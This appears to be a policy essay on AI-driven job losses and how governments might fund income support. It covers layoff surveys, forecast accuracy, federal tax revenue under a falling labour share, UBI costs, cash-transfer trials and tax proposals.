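Gallup asked unemployed people who had been laid off to give the main reason for their layoff in their own words. In early 2026, only 1% named AI or automation. The sample included 660 people whose jobs had disappeared, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, so the 1% represents about seven people. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* reports that 15% mentioned restructuring or downsizing.

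Fewer employers have cut jobs because of AI than expected to. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. In 2026, 39% expected a reduction over the following year. If respondents overestimate by the same proportion again, about 17% will see one. These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how many jobs the organisations cut.

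The public has become more worried about losing jobs to AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 73% of Americans aged 18 to 29 expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among those aged 50 to 64, the share rose only three points, to 72%.

#### Layoffs that companies link to AI

Companies can exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. In the American Bazaar, Konduparty cites a Reuters report that the software company Intuit was laying off 17% of its workforce while increasing its focus on AI. AI may be doing some of those people's work, or Intuit may want to spend their salaries on developing AI products. A company that hired too many people or lost customers has a reason to mention AI, because investors would rather hear about new technology than about mistakes. Some managers may cut jobs because they expect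 AI to do the work later, and then have to hire again if it can't.

The reasons employers give for layoffs can also hide AI's role. Gallup's researchers warn, according to HR Dive, that "restructuring" and "cost-cutting" may reflect decisions in which AI played a part without the workers knowing. A translation agency that loses its customers to a cheaper AI service can truthfully blame its layoffs on falling sales. Freelancers don't appear in layoff announcements. Konduparty mentions Jennifer Schalhoub, a New Jersey writer who lost work and suspects AI, but no employer had to dismiss her. Layoff announcements also omit jobs that firms don't refill when people leave.

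### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasters have generally overestimated job losses and often underestimated AI's abilities. Total employment is still growing 13 years after Frey and Osborne classed 47% of American jobs as at high risk of automation, although they did not forecast job losses. Respondents to McKinsey's survey expected job cuts at more than twice as many organisations as made them.

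The experts surveyed in April and May 2026 made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI's progress. They expected that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* that the same panel had earlier given only a 20% chance that AI would solve, or significantly help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of these. Events with a 20% chance often happen, so this case alone would prove little, but it is consistent with the panel underestimating AI.

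Both kinds of error are likely if AI improves quickly and employers are slow to reorganise around it. In that case, the low number of job losses in 2026 is weak evidence about how many there will be in 2036.

The forecasters also know about different things. AI researchers are well placed to judge what the next models will do, but few have studied how companies change. Economists have studied this, mostly in cases where machines took over only part of people's work. Heads of AI companies see models before the public does, but they also gain when investors believe those models can replace expensive staff. Employers know their own hiring plans best, though McKinsey's results suggest they don't know how quickly they will carry out those plans.

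Workers can reliably say whether they lost a job, but they often can't say why. Young people who never get a first office job know even less, because rejected applicants can't tell whether the employer hired somebody else, ran short of money or gave the work to AI.

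## Income support: trials, costs and proposals

If AI removes jobs or lowers pay, governments will face more demands for support while the income they tax most heavily shrinks. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), from the Congressional Budget Office, gives the sources of American federal revenue in the year to September 2025:

| Source | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | $2,656bn | 51% |
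| Payroll taxes | $1,748bn | 33% |
| Corporate income tax | $452bn | 9% |
| Customs duties | $195bn | 4% |
| Other | $183bn | 3% |

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that only about a fifth of individual income tax comes from business and investment income. The rest comes from wages and pensions, so work provides about three quarters of federal revenue.

### What a lower labour share would cost

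If labour receives 60% of GDP, the federal government collects about 21 cents from each dollar of labour income. It would collect less from owners. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes the government would collect 15 cents from each dollar of new AI profits that goes to the richest fifth of households.

If labour's share fell from 60% to 45% and GDP stayed the same, about $4.5 trillion a year would move from workers to owners. The government would lose roughly six cents in tax on each dollar that moved, or $290 billion, which is between 5% and 6% of its revenue. The loss would be closer to $700 billion if all the owners' additional income were ordinary returns on new equipment, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to be taxed at only about 6%.

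Economic growth could make up for these losses if GDP were about 6% larger in the first case and 15% larger in the second. But spending would also rise. Economists' forecasts imply that 11 million people would leave the labour force if AI advances rapidly, and paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost another $330 billion a year.

Yale University's Budget Lab expects tax revenue to keep growing. It estimates that rapid AI growth would raise revenue by as much as $216 billion a year, or 3.3%, by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labour's share of income stayed at its 2026 level.

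The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, thinks the danger to tax revenue is overstated. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue dropped. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) adds that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market for good. But their staying in work protects revenue only if their new jobs pay about as much as their old ones. A paralegal who becomes a care aide earns 48% less and pays about 48% less payroll tax. Their income tax falls by a larger percentage, because its rates rise with income.

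Dynan and colleagues also look 30 years ahead. In their most disruptive scenario, GDP ends up 35% larger than it would otherwise be, unemployment is two percentage points higher, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. Federal debt is officially projected to rise from 101% to 175% of GDP. In this scenario, it would still be lower than projected by 49% of GDP. If some of the extra income went to high earners' wages instead, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP, because wages are taxed more heavily.

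This improvement would be smaller if the government spent the gains, for example on support for displaced workers. In the mildest scenario, debt falls by 39% of GDP, and 30 of those 39 points come from spending on pensions, benefits and public services growing more slowly than the economy.

### The cost of a universal basic income

A UBI of $1,000 a month for about 270 million American adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year. Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) reports federal receipts of $5.40 trillion and a deficit equal to 6.2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The payment would therefore equal 10% of GDP, or 60% of federal revenue. If the government borrowed the whole amount, the deficit would rise to about 16% of GDP.

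A larger economy could afford the payment more easily. The table takes the growth rates that economists and AI experts forecast for 2050 and applies them to all 24 years until then. It assumes that the payment rises only with prices and that the number of adults stays the same.

| Annual growth | GDP in 2050, in today's prices | Cost of the UBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (economists' overall forecast) | $58tn | 5.6% of GDP |
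| 3.5% (economists, rapid AI progress) | $73tn | 4.4% |
| 5.3% (AI experts, rapid AI progress) | $111tn | 2.9% |

The cost falls as a share of GDP because the payment shrinks relative to people's other income. For the payment to keep up with average incomes, its cost would have to stay at about 10% of GDP.

The gross cost also overstates how much income the UBI redistributes. If a flat tax of 16.2% on $20 trillion of income paid for it, someone earning $30,000 would pay $4,860 and gain $7,140 overall, while someone earning $150,000 would pay $24,300 and lose $12,300 overall. Someone earning about $74,000 would break even.

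Even so, $12,000 a year is only about a quarter of what an average customer service representative earns, so it would not preserve the middle class. Giving every adult the median full-time wage of about $51,000 would cost 43% of today's GDP.

### Ways of supporting incomes

Governments have several alternatives to a UBI, and they could combine them.

| Scheme | Who gets money | How soon it helps | Effect on work | How easily a government could end it |
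|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | people who lose a job | weeks | less pressure to find work | easily, by letting extensions expire |
| Wage insurance | people who move to worse-paid jobs | soon after they start | rewards taking a job, but not finding a better one | easily |
| Wage subsidy | low-paid workers | months | rewards working | fairly easily |
| Negative income tax | people with low earnings | months | takes back part of extra earnings | fairly easily |
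| UBI | every adult | months | less need to work, but no loss of payment for working | by changing one law, though every voter would notice |
| Universal basic capital | everyone | decades | like any investment income | with difficulty, if people own the assets |
| Public pay for care | people who do the work | months or years | requires work | fairly easily, but clients would also lose care |

#### Help for people who lose jobs

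American unemployment insurance usually lasts up to six months and replaces only part of a worker's pay. Dynan and colleagues point out that someone whose occupation is shrinking may need longer to retrain. Extending the benefit would help, but some people would take longer to find work, because people search harder as their benefits run out. The insurance also requires a work history, so it does not cover a graduate who never gets a first job.

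Wage insurance helps people who find work at lower pay. Until its scheme lapsed in 2022, the United States offered this to some workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It paid them half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Without a cap on payments, a paralegal who became an aide would receive about $16,800 a year on top of the new wage of $36,120. Research on the American scheme found that eligible workers were more likely to find new jobs.

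Limiting such a scheme to people displaced by AI would be hard, because workers and employers don't always know why a job disappeared. Covering everyone who loses a job avoids this problem but costs more. It would also give different amounts to two aides doing the same work if one used to be a paralegal.

A wage subsidy tops up low pay, whatever job the worker had before. Employers or customers usually get part of the benefit, because the subsidy attracts more workers and so lowers the wage employers have to offer. Under the assumptions in the earlier example of carers' pay, a subsidy of $2 an hour would raise a carer's income by about 50 cents an hour and cut the cost of care by $1.50. A minimum wage would let carers keep more of the subsidy.

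#### Negative income tax and UBI

A negative income tax pays the full amount to people with no earnings and reduces it as they earn more. If the full amount is $12,000 and the payment shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the results are:

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

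A UBI of $12,000 with a 50% tax on earnings up to $24,000 would give everyone in the table the same total income as they would have under the negative income tax. The main practical difference is that a UBI is paid every month without checking earnings. A negative income tax requires up-to-date information about earnings, because someone who loses a job in March needs the money in April and can't wait until they file a tax return the following year.

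In the interview with Patel, Imas values the negative income tax because it would guarantee a minimum income as soon as it became law. But he worries that under either this tax or UBI, people who cannot earn a living would depend on whoever is in power to keep paying them. Patel objects that any government redistribution has this weakness. Imas replies that people who own shares have property rights, like any other shareholder.

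#### Owning part of the machines

Universal basic capital would take a long time to replace a salary. At a return of 4%, each adult would need $300,000 of assets to receive $12,000 a year. For 270 million adults, that is $81 trillion, about two and a half times GDP. If the government spent 1% of today's GDP (about $1,200 per adult) on shares every year, and the shares returned 5% after inflation, each adult would have roughly $39,000 after 20 years. At a return of 4%, that would pay about $1,600 a year.

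Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership as insurance, since it would pay little if AI stalled and a great deal if AI transformed the economy. The government would have to buy early for this to work, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect large profits. It would also have to choose what to buy, and Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and an unknown robotics company took over its business. A fund that owned a little of every listed company would reduce this risk, but it would miss companies not yet listed.

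#### Paying people to care for others

Governments could also pay people for useful work, as Lee proposed with his stipend for care and community service. Employing ten million people at an aide's average pay would cost about $361 billion a year in wages, a ninth of the cost of the UBI. Some of the money would go to people who already look after relatives without pay, which may be fair to them but would not provide any more care.

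Many people would rather have a job than a payment. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans who imagined a future in which AI and robots do almost all paid work. Of these, 39% preferred to get their income from a guaranteed public job and 31% from a UBI. An experiment in a refugee camp found that work improved people's well-being more than cash alone did, and two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

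That is a stronger argument for offering people jobs than for making all support depend on taking one. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood cite a finding that requiring work in return for support makes sense only if work benefits people in ways they overlook when deciding whether to work. A public job also does little to help people who are too ill to work.

### What cash trials have found

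The largest recent American trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, while research grants paid for the design and analysis.

The participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payment raised their income by 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, which they revised in January 2026, found that:

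- labour force participation was 4.1 percentage points lower than in the comparison group;
- recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and so did their partners;
- recipients' own income, without the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower;
- household income fell by 28 cents for each dollar received.

Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not find better jobs. They were happier in the first year, but not afterwards. The researchers had hoped to see more education or new businesses, but found no clear effect on either.

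Individual responses varied widely around the average. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, which uses earlier estimates, reports that single parents worked 2.8 hours less a week, while people over 30 showed no significant change. One father cut his 50-hour week in half to spend time with his four-year-old son. Another recipient accepted a low-paid job with good prospects and was earning close to $100,000 two years later. Luke Shaefer, a public policy researcher who runs another cash programme, told The 19th (2024) that the effects on employment were modest and rejected the idea that people would "just quit work altogether".

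OpenResearch found that the payments made recipients more likely to consider work important, both for individuals and for society.

Smaller payments have generally had smaller effects. Vivalt and colleagues summarise several other American programmes:

| Programme | Payment | Duration | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Eats | $400 a month | about 10 months | none found |
| Baby's First Years | $333 a month | 6 years | none found among mothers |
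| Compton Pledge | about $450 a month | 2 years | moderate fall in earnings and other income |

#### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One possible explanation is that people spent their dividends at local businesses, which then needed more staff. A trial that pays only a few people in each town cannot show this effect.

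But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, less than a seventh of $12,000 and too little for anyone to give up a career. Oil also pays for it, so Alaskans do not face the higher taxes that a national UBI would require. Nor does a public fund guarantee people an income, even when most voters receive payments from it. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help fill a gap in the state budget, and the state's highest court upheld the cut.

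#### What the trials leave open

People who know their payments will end in three years have good reason to keep their jobs. Permanent payments might lead more of them to leave work, although some may have taken time off during the trial because the money was temporary. A permanent scheme could also change what people study, when they retire and whether their friends think it normal not to work.

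The trials also did not have to raise the money they gave away. A national scheme would need taxes that affect people's decisions, and a payment to everyone could raise rents or force employers to offer more for unpleasant work.

The largest problem with the trials is that they took place when jobs were plentiful. By the end of the OpenResearch trial, 72% of recipients and 74% of the comparison group were employed. In an economy with little paid work, it would hardly matter if a payment made people work two hours less, because employers might not want those hours. It would matter more whether people could live on $1,000 a month for decades, and how they would spend their time. Giving extra income for three years to people who mostly have jobs provides little evidence about either.

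### What to tax

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to move from taxing work to taxing consumption. A tax on spending reaches people however they got their money, and it does not discourage saving the way a tax on investment returns does. For example, $100 invested at 5% a year grows to $265 in 20 years. A tax that takes a fifth of all spending leaves $80 to spend now or $212 after 20 years, so saving still multiplies the money by 2.65. A 20% tax on each year's return lowers the annual return to 4%, which reduces that multiple to 2.19.

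Taxes on consumption usually take a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, because poor people save less. Cash payments can more than make up for this, or the government can tax each person's income minus their savings, at rates that rise with spending. Owners who keep investing are a harder problem. Someone who earns $10 billion, spends $10 million and puts the rest into data centres pays almost no consumption tax relative to their income.

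Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax AI capital directly, but only once AI systems run much of the economy and absorb its resources for their own growth. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. At that rate, funding the UBI would require $81 trillion of taxable AI capital.

Until then, they oppose taxes on robots and compute, because these would discourage useful investment. They would accept a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, if it applied only to consumers. A business that used AI to design a product would not pay the token tax, and its customers would pay tax on the finished product. Korinek serves unpaid on an Anthropic advisory council, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

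A tax on AI alone could not currently pay for a UBI. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending for the following year. A 10% tax on that would raise $140 billion if spending did not fall, enough to give each American adult $43 a month. The industry could grow far larger, but this calculation is good evidence against promising a generous UBI before then.

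#### Would workers pay for a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel have argued that if labour's share of income falls to zero, a worldwide progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces that such a tax would hurt workers before that point is reached. If investors want 5% after tax, a 20% tax on returns means projects must earn 6.25% before tax. Fewer projects go ahead, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall.

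This objection is strong while machines make workers more productive, but weaker when machines mostly replace them. In Restrepo's simplest model of full automation, the wage does not depend on the amount of compute, so a tax that reduced compute would not lower pay. But it is hard to know which kind of investment a tax would discourage, because data centres can be used both to make workers more productive and to replace them.

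Governments could avoid much of this problem by taxing income that does not come from useful investment. A tax on the undeveloped value of land does not reduce the supply of land, and investors would still fund a project if the tax took only monopoly profits beyond what they needed to fund it. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing both, along with income from radio spectrum and unique collections of data. However, high profits may also be a reward for taking a large risk, and tax officials cannot easily distinguish these from monopoly profits.

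### The messy middle

Imas and Trammell discussed with Patel a danger that the policy researcher Molly Kinder calls the "messy middle". AI could take many people's jobs before it makes the economy rich enough to compensate them. Suppose AI replaces ten million workers who each cost $70,000 a year:

| Cost of AI, compared with the workers | Total saving | Saving per displaced worker |
|---|---|---|
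| 95% | $35bn | $3,500 |
| 50% | $350bn | $35,000 |
| 10% | $630bn | $63,000 |

In the top row, ten million people lose their salaries and society gains very little to share with them. Trammell thinks this is possible, but only in a narrow range of cases, because AI would have to be just slightly cheaper than people across many occupations. Technology good enough to eliminate that many jobs would probably also make the economy grow quickly. Patel added that an AI able to replace all software engineers could probably do much other office work too, which would increase the savings.

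This is a good argument that there would be enough wealth for everyone, but the government might still collect little of it. If owners received all the savings in the bottom row and the government took 15%, it would have about $9,450 for each displaced worker. Some of the savings would instead reach customers as lower prices, which would help everyone a little but fall far short of what displaced workers need.

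Support can also fail because people disagree about who should get it. Patel gives the example of a Meta employee who earned $200,000 before losing the job to AI. The government may not know that AI was the cause, and people who work for much less would resent paying such a person a full salary. Wage insurance would only partly reduce this resentment.

Imas pointed out that governments acted quickly during the pandemic because unemployment jumped, and he expects that they would treat a sudden rise of two or three percentage points as an emergency. He is more afraid of a slow "drip", in which people keep moving into worse-paid jobs without a crisis, and gives displaced telephone operators as an example. Official unemployment might hardly change, so voters with secure jobs could fail to notice until millions of people had lost part of their income.

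### Proposals in 2026

Several people who profit from AI want to change how the United States taxes wealth. Dynan and colleagues quote the investor Vinod Khosla, who asked whether capital gains should be taxed at the same rates as ordinary income. Amodei told billionaires they should support a good version of progressive taxation, or they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, warned that AI could widen inequality unless more people own shares.

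Khosla's idea would raise less from AI's largest owners than it seems to. Americans pay tax on a gain only when they sell, and their heirs pay nothing on gains made before they inherit. A founder who keeps $10 billion of shares for life can avoid capital gains tax on them, however high the rate. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) quotes the Yale researcher John Iselin as saying the government will leave "a lot of revenue on the table" unless it substantially changes how it taxes capital income.

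Think tanks disagree about whether AI needs special taxes. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy's *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026) suggests higher taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations, and taxes on some specific costs that AI imposes. The Tax Foundation prefers reforms that would be sound however AI develops. Its reply to Khosla and OpenAI's Sam Altman in Fortune (2026) argues that existing taxes already reach AI's gains. Loudoun County in Virginia, for example, could lower residents' taxes in 2025 partly because its data centres paid so much property tax, though a town elsewhere whose call centre has closed gets none of that money.

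The federal government already has a very small form of universal basic capital. The July 2025 law that cut Medicaid also provides $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. The accounts provide no income to adults who lose their jobs before then.

Congress has shown little interest in a larger response. Douglas Elmendorf, one of Dynan's co-authors and a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of lawmakers dealing with AI's effects on taxes and spending.
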